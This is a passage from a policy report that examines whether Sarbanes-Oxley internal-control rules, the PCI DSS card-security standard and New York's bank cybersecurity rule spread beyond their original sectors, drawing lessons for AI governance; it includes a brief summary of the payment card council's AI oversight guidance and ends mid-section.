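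At a hypothetical furniture company, a purchasing clerk can add suppliers to the payment system. The clerk could add a fake supplier and pay it, so the company requires a manager to approve each new one. At the end of the year, management pulls the records of 40 new suppliers and finds no approval for six. It then checks whether another control, such as the finance director's monthly review of spending, would have caught a fake supplier. If none would, and the payments could be large enough to distort the accounts, management has found a material weakness and must report that its controls are ineffective. The auditor runs separate tests and reaches its own conclusion.

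Before Sarbanes-Oxley, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required public companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. A 1991 banking law also required larger banks to report on their controls and have an auditor attest to the report. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley closely resembles the 1991 requirement. In effect, it took a statute to extend this financial-sector practice to listed companies in every industry.

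### How a voluntary framework became the yardstick

Management needs criteria for judging whether its controls are "effective". In 1985 a group of accounting and finance associations formed the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) to fund an inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. In 1992 COSO published a voluntary framework that divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, the integrity and discipline that leaders set), risk assessment, control activities such as the supplier approval above, information and communication, and monitoring.

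In its Section 404 rules, the SEC told management to use a suitable, recognised framework developed by a body of experts through due process. The SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee auditors, both cited COSO's framework as an example. Neither mandates it, as GAO notes, but it became the usual choice. Auditors trained on it, and a company using another framework would have had to justify the choice to its auditor for little gain. COSO updated the framework in 2013 and has since published guidance on applying it to AI.

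COSO's framework became a de facto standard among listed companies because a binding rule required them to measure themselves against a framework, and regulators named COSO's as an example. No such rule exists for the FS AI RMF, the financial industry's own AI framework.

### Charities

The best evidence on charities comes from a 2005 survey by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. The institute randomly sampled US charities with annual receipts of at least $25,000, oversampled large ones, and weighted the answers to represent the whole group. In all, 5,115 charities replied, 41% of those approached. Ostrower (2007), in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, reported that 67% had outside audits and half had a written conflict-of-interest policy. Among charities with such a policy, 47% had created or revised it since the Act, compared with 46% for whistleblower policies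 and 54% for separate audit committees.

The 67% audit figure is weak evidence of Sarbanes-Oxley's influence because audits were already common before the Act. Listed companies already had to publish audited accounts, and Massachusetts had required audits of larger charities since the late 1970s. The 47% figure is more informative because it covers changes made in a specific period, but it applies to only half the charities. Fewer than one charity in four had written or changed a conflict-of-interest policy in about three years, including any that only edited a paragraph.

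Ostrower then examined which charities had six practices related to the Act, holding size, field of work and other factors constant. Charities with corporate members on their boards were more likely to have each practice except document retention. Ostrower took this as support for the idea that directors bring practices with them from the corporate world. This is plausible, and AI policies could spread the same way. But charities that can attract corporate directors may already have been more formally run, and a survey at a single date cannot show which came first.

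Charities that relied on government funding were also more likely to have audits and conflict-of-interest, whistleblower and document policies. Ostrower's simpler explanation here was that government money often comes with such requirements. If so, the charities were obeying their funders, some of whom had been asking for audits long before Enron collapsed.

Charities also had their own scandals, so a charity that tightened its rules in 2003 might have done so without the Act. After the September 2001 attacks, many people gave money to the Red Cross for the victims, and it used some of that money for other operations. *Confidence in the Nonprofit Sector Through Sarbanes-Oxley-Style Reforms* (Mead, 2008) cites a poll from that December in which 60% of Americans were following the story fairly or very closely, more than were following Enron's bankruptcy.

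Nezhina and Brudney (2009), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, dealt with this problem more directly by surveying a representative sample of nonprofits and modelling how far each had adopted the Act's provisions, taking into account the accountability practices it already had before 2002. Those earlier practices largely determined the level of adoption. After allowing for them, the study found only modest adoption, contrary to previous studies. The nonprofit's size and its chief executive's familiarity with the Act and attitude towards it also mattered. Ostrower's survey is the better guide to how common the practices were in 2005, but Nezhina and Brudney's result deserves more weight on whether the Act caused them.

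Both studies rely on self-reported data. Ostrower warned that respondents may choose flattering answers, which could make the percentages too high, although this should not distort comparisons between types of charity. A questionnaire also cannot show whether anyone follows a policy. A charity can report having a conflict-of-interest policy even if a board member signs the form and later votes for a cousin's building firm.

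The results also depend on which nonprofits are sampled. Another survey, which Mead cites, found that 97% of nonprofits had audits, thirty percentage points above the Urban Institute's figure. More than a third of the charities in Ostrower's weighted results spent less than $100,000 a year, and an audit could easily cost a charity of that size several per cent of its budget.

### Private companies

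The evidence on private companies is thinner, and much of it comes from firms that sell related services. Robert Half Management Resources, which supplies accounting and finance professionals, surveyed 1,359 finance chiefs of private companies. CFO, a publication for finance executives, reported that 48% said their companies had adjusted their accounting and reporting processes since new regulations, including Sarbanes-Oxley, were introduced. Among those who named an area, 44% mentioned payroll and benefits, 37% purchasing, and only 22% the financial close, the end-of-period work of finalising the accounts. The last figure is surprisingly low for a law about financial reporting. Some of these companies may have changed their processes for reasons unrelated to the Act.

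Savich, an accountant writing in the *Journal of Accountancy*, described two surveys from January 2006. In PricewaterhouseCoopers' survey of chief executives of fast-growing private companies, 27% said their companies had adopted practices from the Act in areas such as governance and transparency, and 73% opposed any rule imposing its provisions on companies like theirs. The law firm Foley & Lardner surveyed 36 private companies and 20 nonprofits. The private companies tended to choose the least expensive reforms and avoid costly ones such as Section 404 audits of internal controls. Respondents put their governance costs at $105,000 a year on average, 26% more than before the Act.

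These surveys are small, but others have relied on them heavily. Mead argues that nonprofits were adopting the Act's principles willingly, citing a 2006 Foley study in which 90% of nonprofits had introduced or planned to introduce rules on independent directors. If those were the same 20 nonprofits, that is 18 organisations.

Savich describes three reasons for some private companies to go further. A company planning to list its shares within two or three years would soon need the controls anyway. An owner hoping to sell to a listed company might get a better price with the controls in place. Some banks were also asking borrowers for stronger internal controls before lending. Savich gives no figures for the banks' requests, but they could affect far more firms than the other two reasons, since most private companies never list and many need to borrow.

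### Staying small to stay out

Some companies near the size threshold for Section 404, Sarbanes-Oxley's internal-control rules, went to considerable trouble to avoid them. The SEC divides listed companies by public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float of at least $75 million had to comply from late 2004, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the deadline for smaller ones.

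*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) tested whether companies were keeping their float under the threshold. It used a difference-in-differences design, measuring how the gap between companies under the threshold and somewhat larger ones changed from January 1999–September 2001, before the Act existed, to June 2003–December 2005. The larger companies had a total market value of no more than $150 million and had already crossed the threshold. They had little reason to manage their float around it, because for most of the later period they could escape the requirements only if both revenue and float fell below $25 million for two years running.

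After the Act, companies under the threshold were 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay under it the following year than the earlier pattern would imply. Across the whole sample, the likelihood of being under the threshold was 77%. These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter. The SEC measures a company's float on the last trading day of that quarter, so a temporarily low share price could keep a company under the threshold.

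This is scope reduction by a whole company, and shareholders may have lost growth as a result. The study does not test whether managers thought compliance would waste shareholders' money or disliked controls that limited their own privileges. Crossing the threshold also brought earlier filing deadlines, so Section 404 may not explain the whole effect.

Later research is mixed on whether companies continued to avoid attestation. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to change the thresholds, cites a 2022 study by Dhammika Dharmapala. The study found that clustering just below $75 million was more common in 2003–2009 but had virtually disappeared in 2010–2015. Lower costs gave companies less reason to avoid attestation. According to an SEC study, the average cost fell from about $821,000 before regulators simplified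 the process in 2007 to $584,000 afterwards. However, another study the SEC cites found clustering around three float thresholds between 1992 and 2018.

Other companies left the public markets. The sample in Gao and colleagues shrank from 2,547 companies in the earlier period to 1,291 in the later one, which they attribute to both a market downturn and departures. In one study they cite, companies that "went dark" by voluntarily ending their SEC registration had a median market value of only about $4 million. Even a modest audit bill is a serious expense for a company that size, so these exits are poor evidence of what a larger company would do.

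### Who buys an attestation voluntarily?

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies under the $75 million threshold from Section 404(b). They must still assess their own controls under Section 404(a), and they may still pay an auditor for an opinion on them. These companies would be the most likely to adopt internal-control attestation voluntarily, because they already have an auditor, outside investors and a management report for the auditor to check.

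Few exempt companies voluntarily buy an audit of their internal controls. GAO counted the buyers for 2005–2011, and the SEC estimated their share for 2024. The two agencies defined exempt companies slightly differently, so the shares are more comparable than the totals.

| Year | Exempt companies | Bought an attestation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 | 1.3% |
| 2007 | 5,530 | 160 | 2.9% |
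| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 | 6.9% |
| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 | 5.7% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 | 5.5% |
| 2024 | about 3,200 | fewer than 200 | under 6% |

Even the 2009 peak probably overstates voluntary demand. The SEC was due to extend the requirement to small companies in 2010, and GAO thinks some of them complied early for that reason. After Congress blocked the extension, the number complying voluntarily fell by 31% in two years, while the number of exempt companies fell by only 13%.

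Attestation was expensive. GAO estimated from a survey that companies worth less than $10 billion that obtained an attestation in 2012 paid about $350,000 for it on average, or 29% of their audit fees. GAO later studied 98 companies in the year they lost their exemption and found that median audit fees rose by about $219,000 that year.

Between 2005 and 2011, an average of 7.5% of the exempt companies that bought an audit of their internal controls had to correct previously published accounts in a given year, against 8.9% of those that did not. The difference is small, and may exist because better-run companies were more willing to be audited. The SEC interprets the low take-up as a sign that most exempt companies thought the costs outweighed the benefits, but adds that a company may ignore benefits to others, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. The same problem would arise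 with AI, because the people harmed by a carelessly deployed system are often not the ones who would pay for an independent check of it.

Thousands of small listed companies must by law assess their own internal controls and publish the result, without an auditor checking it. Between 2021 and 2024, about 42% of the smallest class of listed companies reported ineffective controls, against about 5% of the largest class. A quarter of the small ones did so four years in a row. Some gap is to be expected, because small companies have fewer staff to divide duties between, and large companies may repair a weakness before the year ends and never have to report it. But many small companies report ineffective controls every year and continue to operate with them. A rule that only requires a company to assess and disclose its AI risks could likewise lead companies to report the same problems every year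 without fixing them.

### Copying by law

Some states also passed laws applying parts of the Act to charities. California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires charities with gross revenue of at least $2 million to produce audited accounts and have an audit committee that includes no staff. According to Mead, Connecticut, New Hampshire and West Virginia also passed reforms, and seven other states considered them.

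Lawmakers were warier of provisions on internal controls. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, proposed in 2003 that officers of large charities certify their accounts and state that their internal controls were sufficient. He dropped the provision after legislators showed little enthusiasm. Massachusetts legislators rejected a certification requirement. Mead supported certification, audits and audit committees for charities, and argued that these reforms were cheap, since charities with revenue of $2 million to $3.8 million that chose to have an audit spent an average of 0.37% of revenue on it. None of the three reforms would have required an auditor to give an opinion on a charity's controls.

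The Internal Revenue Service used a lighter method. It redesigned Form 990, the annual return that most larger charities file, and since the 2008 tax year charities have reported on it whether they have conflict-of-interest, whistleblower and document-retention policies. Tax law does not require these policies. But the returns are public, so donors can see a "no", and the easiest way to avoid one is to write the policy. The form therefore encourages charities to adopt policies but gives them no particular reason to follow them.

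The strongest evidence that something closer to attestation spread beyond listed companies comes from Pennsylvania charities. *Impact of Sarbanes-Oxley and IRS Form 990 on Nonprofit Organizations in Pennsylvania* (Kisow, 2014) reports a 2010 survey answered by 153 charities, a third of those sent questionnaires. Of these, 73.3% had a formal mechanism for assessing internal controls, and 69.7% said their auditor issued a separate report on those controls. Taken literally, the second figure is more than ten times the share of exempt listed companies that buy an attestation.

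The "separate report" that charities described is probably not the auditor's opinion on internal control that Section 404(b) requires. Auditors of charities that spend substantial federal grants must report in writing on internal control under government auditing standards, but they don't have to give an opinion on whether the controls are effective. Ordinary auditing standards also require auditors to write to the board about serious weaknesses they find. A charity's director could reasonably count either as "a separate report". Larger charities were also over-represented, and only 28.1% of respondents described themselves as very familiar with Sarbanes-Oxley. Kisow's figure shows that many charities receive some written comment from an auditor on their controls, but not that they paid for a Section 404(b) audit.

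Other countries copied parts of the Act. Japan required listed companies to assess their controls from financial years beginning in April 2008, with an auditor's opinion on management's report. Canada's securities regulators proposed a close copy of Section 404 in 2005, including the auditor's attestation. They dropped the attestation in 2006, after seeing what American companies were paying, and settled for certification by the chief executive and finance chief. Britain's corporate governance code calls for boards of listed companies to declare whether their material controls are effective, for financial years from January 2026, but does not require an auditor's opinion. All these rules apply to listed companies, so they are evidence that the Act's approach spread to other countries, but not that it spread to unlisted companies.

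### Was it the price?

Much of the evidence, though not all, fits the view that Sarbanes-Oxley's cheap policies spread but its costly auditor attestation did not. Private companies in the Foley survey chose the least expensive reforms, over 94% of exempt listed companies go without an attestation, and Canada copied Section 404 except for the auditor attestation.

Expensive controls spread too, but only where funders or the law required them, whereas cheap policies needed only a question on a public form. In Ostrower's survey, two-thirds of charities had an outside audit, one of the more expensive practices, while fewer had a conflict-of-interest policy, which costs almost nothing to write. Funders and state laws had required audits for years. Japan's listed companies likewise pay for attestation because the law requires it.

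Independent validation is the demanding part of banks' AI practice, and it resembles an attestation far more than a conflict-of-interest policy. A company outside finance can adopt an AI policy for the price of a few hours' legal work. The record of Section 404(b) gives little reason to expect such a company to pay for validation as well, unless a customer, lender or insurer asks to see the results.

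Congress and the SEC have narrowed the attestation requirement. In 2012 Congress excused most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue, a change that Cooley's *SEC Amends 'Accelerated Filer' Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020) called controversial because supporters of attestation consider it a critical protection for investors. By 2024 the requirement covered about 2,700 of the nearly 6,000 companies filing annual reports on the SEC's domestic forms.

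In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further. Under the plan, which Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) summarises, companies would need an attestation of their controls only if they had been filing reports for five years and had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running. The SEC estimates that this would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those now covered. The 1,146 companies that remained would still account for 93.5% of the market's total public float.

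Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, objected that exemption from attestation would become the default for about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed. Congress had meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary. Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Spread over 1,596 companies, that is about $250,000 each, close to GAO's estimate.

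If the SEC adopts the plan, those companies will no longer have to buy the attestation, and the number that keep buying it will show how much they value an independent opinion. This will be more revealing than the choices exempt companies have made so far, because the newly exempted companies have already paid to set up their controls and get them through an auditor's tests. Keeping the attestation would cost them only the annual fee.

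## Did the payment card security standard spread beyond card data?

Sarbanes-Oxley's auditor attestation rarely spread unless a law or a funder demanded it. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) spread to almost every industry, though few laws required it. Any organization that wants to accept Visa or Mastercard, whether a florist, hospital, university or charity, agrees by contract to follow it.

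The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard, not a regulator's rule. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, Visa developed the first version, released in December 2004, and in 2006 the main card brands announced the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to maintain it. The standard's history is therefore evidence about whether one that began in finance can spread beyond it, but only weak evidence about whether other companies copy what bank examiners want.

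A restaurant that protects card numbers under PCI DSS is following a standard it agreed to. The standard's presence in every industry therefore shows how widely it applies, not that it has spread beyond card data. It would have spread if the restaurant also used the same controls for its payroll and booking records, which the card brands don't require.

### From the card brand to the shop

PCI DSS has twelve main requirements. They cover firewalls, secure settings, encryption, software updates, access rights, logs, regular testing and written policies, among other things. They apply to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, and to the systems connected to those that do. The duty passes down a chain of contracts:

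1. **The card brand** makes compliance part of the rules of its network. PCI SSC only writes the standard. PCI SSC says that it does not enforce compliance or monitor how anyone implements it, and each brand runs its own programme.
2. **The acquiring bank**, or acquirer, processes card payments for merchants. It accepts the network's rules in return for access, and it answers to the brand for the merchants it signs up.
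3. **The merchant** signs an agreement with the acquirer that includes the duty to follow PCI DSS. It usually also promises to reimburse the acquirer for any charge the brand makes on its account.
4. **The service provider**, such as a web host, gets the duty from the merchant. PCI DSS itself tells merchants to list the providers that handle card data for them, obtain written acknowledgement of responsibility, and check each provider's compliance at least once a year.

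Penalties also pass by contract from card networks to acquirers and then to merchants. Landry's, a US restaurant and hospitality group, had card data stolen from its payment systems in 2014 and 2015. Visa and Mastercard charged its acquirer, a JPMorgan Chase company, about $20 million. Landry's refused to reimburse the acquirer, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held that the contract required Landry's to pay. P.F. Chang's, a restaurant chain, faced about $1.9 million in similar charges, and in 2016 a court ruled that its cyber insurance did not cover them.

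Those sums followed breaches, but brands can also fine an acquirer because a merchant is not compliant. Most published figures for such fines come from companies that sell compliance services. Losing the ability to accept cards is a heavier threat. An acquirer that drops a merchant for breaking PCI DSS can add it to a Mastercard database that other acquirers consult, where the entry stays for five years. Few shops could survive without accepting cards, so an industry contract can have as much force as a statute.

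The acquirer, though, earns fees from the merchants it polices. Many acquirers charge small merchants a monthly fee for not submitting their compliance paperwork, and a shop can pay it for years without improving its security.

### Who checks

PCI SSC intends the standard for merchants of every size, but the card brands decide who has to prove compliance, sorting merchants into levels by number of transactions. Merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year are in Visa's top level and need an annual on-site assessment and a formal report, usually by an outside assessor whom PCI SSC has qualified. Below that level, most merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and the acquirer tells the smallest whether they have to submit one.

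Only the largest merchants routinely buy something like an attestation. The owner of a corner shop instead fills in a checklist about security measures such as firewalls. The card brands can move a merchant to a higher level after a breach.

### How a shop shrinks its scope

PCI SSC has several questionnaires, and the one a merchant must answer depends on how it takes payments. This gives merchants a strong reason to rearrange their systems. *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2026), a practitioner's reference page from the Compliance Atlas, states that "Every PCI strategy is, at its heart, a scoping strategy."

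Merchants have four main methods of keeping systems out of the standard's scope. *Network segmentation* puts the systems that handle card data on a separate network, cut off from the rest of the business. *Tokenisation* replaces a card number with a substitute that is useless to a thief, while a payment provider keeps the real number. With an *outsourced payment page*, the customer types the card number into the provider's page, so the shop's server never receives it. *Point-to-point encryption* scrambles the number inside the card terminal, so the till cannot read it. According to PCI SSC, encryption alone does not take a system out of scope, for example if the key is kept alongside the data.

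An imaginary outdoor-clothing shop has a website and a single network of 60 systems: eight tills, a payment server, a web server, an order database, and 49 others, including office computers, warehouse scanners and the loyalty scheme database. The tills and the website handle card numbers, and everything else connects to them.

| Step | Systems still in scope |
|---|---|
| Everything shares one network | 60 |
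| A firewall separates the tills, payment server, web server and order database | 12, counting the firewall |
| A payment provider hosts the checkout page and returns tokens | 11, because the order database no longer holds card numbers |
| Encrypting terminals replace card entry at the tills | 9: eight terminals and the web server |

The shop has removed 85% of its systems from the standard's scope, and fewer requirements apply to the remaining nine. The full questionnaire for merchants has about 250 requirements, compared with about 30 for a merchant that outsources its payment page. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) PCI DSS v4* (2026), which matches the standard's requirements to a general catalogue of controls, takes 34 pages to cover the full questionnaire, four for the short one and three for the version for shops with encrypting terminals.

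These steps are legitimate. A shop that holds no card numbers cannot lose them, and the card brands are happy for shops to stop holding them. But PCI DSS had protected the loyalty database only because it shared a network with the tills, which meant the shop had to patch it promptly, restrict access to it and review its logs. The cheapest way to comply takes the database off that network, so the card brands no longer require those protections, although it still holds customers' names, addresses and birthdays.

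### Do the controls reach other data anyway?

Some spillover beyond card data is likely. A company that buys a log-monitoring tool for its card systems may find it easy to connect its personnel files too, and staff who learn to install critical updates within a month may do so on every system. The extra cost is small when one team runs all the systems. Based on the cost comparison for financial rules in general, these controls are the most likely to spread within a firm.

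Direct evidence is scarce. In *Beyond PCI*, slides for a European meeting of the PCI Security Standards Council, Breat recommends the payment card standard, PCI DSS, as a baseline for protecting any sensitive data. Breat, who leads Verizon's security consulting in southern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, matches its controls to those in the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, the rules of the SWIFT bank messaging network, and TISAX, a security assessment scheme from the car industry. Breat argues that a company facing several audits can build one set of controls and reuse it. Companies that did this would be extending the standard beyond card data, but the slides are a consultant's recommendation and don't count the firms that have done so.

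Breat also warns that "not everything lives in the CDE" (the cardholder data environment) and advises companies to work out which standard applies to each system. A company that follows this advice will manage its standards together but won't necessarily apply card rules to every system.

In July 2026, PCI SSC published *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, which maps its card standard to a general one. Merchants can use the map to show that their card controls also contribute to NIST's outcomes. Companies would have less need for such a map if they already treated PCI DSS as the general standard.

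### How many keep it up?

Companies struggle to keep PCI DSS controls in place all year, even for card data. Verizon, which sells assessments, has published compliance figures since 2010. Its main measure is the share of organisations with every applicable control in place at an interim check, some months before the annual assessment.

| Year of assessment | Fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls missing |
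|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The rate was also low earlier in the decade. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, reported that 80% of organisations failed the interim check in the 2015 edition and 88.9% in the 2014 edition.

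The latest figure, 14.3% for 2023, is the share of organisations with every control in place at an interim check, not the share that passed their annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations checked had passed an earlier assessment, and they still had time to fix what the check found. The last column is steadier, and the average organisation was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though almost four times as many had every control in place in 2016. Verizon partly blames the low 2023 figure on the work of moving to a new version of the standard, which took effect in March 2024.

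The sample is also small and far from random. It comes from six assessment companies, including Verizon, which does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 63 organisations in 2023, nine of them fully compliant, and about 34 in 2022. Even if those 63 had been chosen at random, the true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. In 2018, by contrast, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* described a database of about 2,400 reports that grew by about 400 a year. The long decline in compliance may therefore partly reflect which organisations remained in the sample. The figures also exclude the millions of small merchants that assess themselves, because every organisation in the sample had a formal assessment.

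In 2023, 96.9% of organisations had documented policies for managing their firewalls, but only 72.3% fully met the requirement to keep an inventory of the systems in scope. The largest gap was in regular vulnerability scans, where 38.5% of checks failed. Written policies stay in place between audits, but tasks that must be repeated every quarter tend to lapse. If companies let this work slip even with a contract, an assessor and a threat to their card payments, companies that copy the standard voluntarily will probably do worse.

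### Does compliance prevent breaches?

The main study linking PCI compliance to breaches is old and comes from an interested party, Verizon, which assesses companies' compliance. Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010) covered Verizon's first compliance report, which found that organisations that had suffered a breach were 50% less likely to be compliant than Verizon's ordinary assessment clients.

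That comparison is consistent with the claim that compliance protects companies, but there are other possible explanations. Well-run companies may be both more compliant and harder to break into. Investigators called in after a theft also know that something failed and search until they find it, while an ordinary assessor checks only a sample of systems. The retailer Target said that it had passed its assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began taking some 40 million card numbers. They also took contact details for up to 70 million people, which PCI DSS does not cover.

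### What legislators did with it

A series of large card thefts, beginning with the one the retailer TJX disclosed in January 2007, led some US states to write parts of the standard into law.

Minnesota was the first state to turn part of PCI DSS into law, adopting a single rule in 2007. Its Plastic Card Security Act forbids businesses to keep the security code, the PIN verification number or the full magnetic-stripe data after a payment has gone through, though they have 48 hours to delete the data for PIN debit payments. A business that breaks the rule and suffers a breach must reimburse banks for costs such as issuing new cards. The Act does not mention PCI DSS, but the standard contained much the same prohibition.

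Nevada's 2009 law went furthest, requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, including any changes the council later makes. Businesses that hold personal information but don't take cards have a separate, much lighter duty, chiefly to encrypt that information when they send it outside their own secure systems or move storage devices beyond their control. Legislators could have applied the whole standard to everyone, but they limited it to businesses that accept cards. Companies that comply with whichever duty applies to them are not liable for damages after a breach unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it.

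In 2010, Washington State rewarded compliance with PCI DSS instead of requiring it. Large merchants and payment processors that fail to take reasonable care can owe banks the cost of replacing cards after a breach, but not if they had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the year before the breach. The card brands cannot remove this protection by later declaring that the company was never compliant. The law's threshold for merchants is more than six million card transactions a year, the same number as Visa's top level. A shared number like this is better evidence that the industry's rules influenced the law than a general resemblance between the two texts.

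In 2007 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, vetoed a bill on retailers' handling of card data. He argued that the industry could already impose its standards by contract and was better placed to keep them up to date.

Later laws give PCI DSS a smaller role. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The company can choose one of several general frameworks, including NIST's, but if it relies on PCI DSS it must also conform to another recognised framework. Connecticut adopted the same requirement in 2021, for protection against punitive damages, and Iowa's 2023 law resembles Ohio's. Utah's 2021 law accepts PCI DSS for the kind of data the standard was designed to protect. In 2025 Texas adopted protection from punitive damages for businesses with fewer than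 250 employees.

PCI DSS had been in use for fourteen years by 2018, but when legislators looked for a standard for data in general, they chose NIST's voluntary framework and similar ones. PCI DSS was written around card numbers and leaves out much of what a hospital or a school needs to protect. Their choice counts against the idea that wide reach turns a specialised standard into a general one.

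### Reasonable care in court

When a merchant loses card data and a bank sues for negligence, the bank will cite PCI DSS as evidence of what a careful merchant does, and the merchant will cite its certificate of compliance. Under ordinary negligence law, an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. Judges have let banks' negligence claims proceed on allegations of this kind, including against Target in 2014, where the banks also relied on the Minnesota Act. But Target settled, as most such defendants do, so courts have seldom had to decide how much violating the standard proves.

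Some courts have refused to go even that far. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected claims by banks against Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain, because the card networks' contracts already divided up the losses and the judges saw no reason to let the banks recover for negligence as well. A strong private standard can therefore make courts less likely to create a public one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has come closest to stating the standard's limits. Its 2015 settlement with the hotel company Wyndham relies on annual PCI DSS audits but covers only cardholder data. The same month, the FTC settled with LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection and held far more sensitive data than card numbers. One commissioner dissented, partly because LifeLock had PCI DSS certification. The majority replied that certification matters but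 cannot by itself establish reasonable security.

### The council's rules for AI

PCI SSC's guidance on AI reaches businesses that no financial regulator supervises. Its *AI Principles*, from September 2025, requires only that AI systems in scope meet the existing requirements, and the rest is advice. Companies should keep passwords and unprotected card data away from AI systems, give each system its own limited credentials, and be able to switch it off. They should log what it does, where possible including prompts and reasoning, and hold one named person responsible. Incident plans should treat AI systems as possible malicious insiders. An AI system may isolate part of a network during an attack without waiting for approval, but a person should oversee how software is built and released.

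The council followed this with a longer supplement in 2026, covering both AI inside payment systems and attacks that use AI (Malone, 2026, *Just Published*). It calls for a human to approve AI agents' actions that involve cardholder data (Pogorelec, October 2026, *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*). This overlaps with the human-in-the-loop controls that OCC examiners may look for at banks, but it could also apply to a florist whose shopping assistant takes orders. Supplements add no requirements to PCI DSS, so for now an acquirer can enforce only the standard itself.

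The council also suggests that merchants give AI agents tokens or single-use card numbers, which limit both the damage an agent can do and how far the standard applies to it. The florist's assistant can then take orders without seeing a real card number. The standard never covered the software that screens the florist's job applicants.

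## Were bank rules on cybersecurity and models copied outside banking?

In 2016 the FTC asked the public whether it should write PCI DSS into the Safeguards Rule, its data-security rule for financial companies that bank regulators do not supervise. No commenter supported the idea. Mastercard, which had helped create PCI DSS, argued that the card networks had designed it for their own industry and that it would not suit other financial firms.

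When the FTC proposed a stricter rule in 2019, it borrowed from a New York regulation for banks and insurers. The FTC cited the source of nearly every new requirement in the proposal's footnotes (Federal Register, 2019).

### New York's rule and its descendants

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. In February 2017 it issued a cybersecurity regulation, usually called Part 500. Firms must put one person in charge of security, assess their risks in writing, test their defences, encrypt sensitive data, and report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours. Part 500 is binding, unlike SR 11-7, the 2011 bank guidance on models.

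Eight months later the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, approved a model law on data security for insurers, which takes effect only in states that enact it. The NAIC based it largely on Part 500, according to Mondaq's *Innovation, Cybersecurity and Technology (H) Committee*, and in June 2025 its cybersecurity group was still hearing from New York about later amendments.

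By 9 March 2026, 28 jurisdictions had adopted the model law, according to the official count in NAIC (2026). That is half of the association's 56 members after more than eight years, whereas 49 jurisdictions had adopted its 2020 revisions to its model law on insurance groups. The count of 28 may be too high, because the association does not judge whether each state's law contains every element of the model (NAIC, *Implementation of Model Act #668*, 2026).

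The FTC based its 2019 proposal mainly on Part 500 and the NAIC's model law, but adopted neither in full. The footnotes make it possible to list what it copied and what it changed:

| Requirement in the FTC's proposal | Source | What the FTC changed |
|---|---|---|
| One person responsible for security | Part 500 | Nothing of substance |
| Written risk assessment | Part 500 | The criteria need not be in writing |
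| Multi-factor login (a password plus, say, a code from a device) | Part 500 | Limited it to access to customer information |
| Encryption | Both | Combined the model law's format with Part 500's rule that the security chief must approve any alternative |
| Inventory of data and systems | Model law | Nothing of substance |
| Logs that reveal intrusions | Model law | Dropped a duty to be able to reconstruct financial transactions |
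| Continuous monitoring, or yearly simulated attacks and twice-yearly scans | Part 500 | Added it to an existing duty to test |
| Staff training and monitoring of authorised users | Part 500 | Nothing of substance |
| Incident response plan | Part 500 | Covers customer information, not keeping the business running |
| Review of changes to systems | Neither | The FTC's own addition |

Some of the FTC's edits were improvements. Part 500 listed text messages as an example of a second login factor, and the FTC removed the example because attackers can intercept texts. Others were drafting choices, such as using the model law's wording because it fit more easily into the existing rule.

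Two of the five commissioners, Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented. JD Supra quotes their objection that New York's regulations were two years old and that the FTC had no data on their "impact and efficacy". The majority asked for such data in the same proposal, then finalized the rule in the Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The law firm Alston & Bird says the final wording on logins and encryption closely tracks Part 500. The main provisions took effect in June 2023, six months later than planned. The FTC therefore copied Part 500 before anyone knew how well it worked, so its choice is weak evidence of whether the controls prevent breaches.

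### How far "financial" stretches

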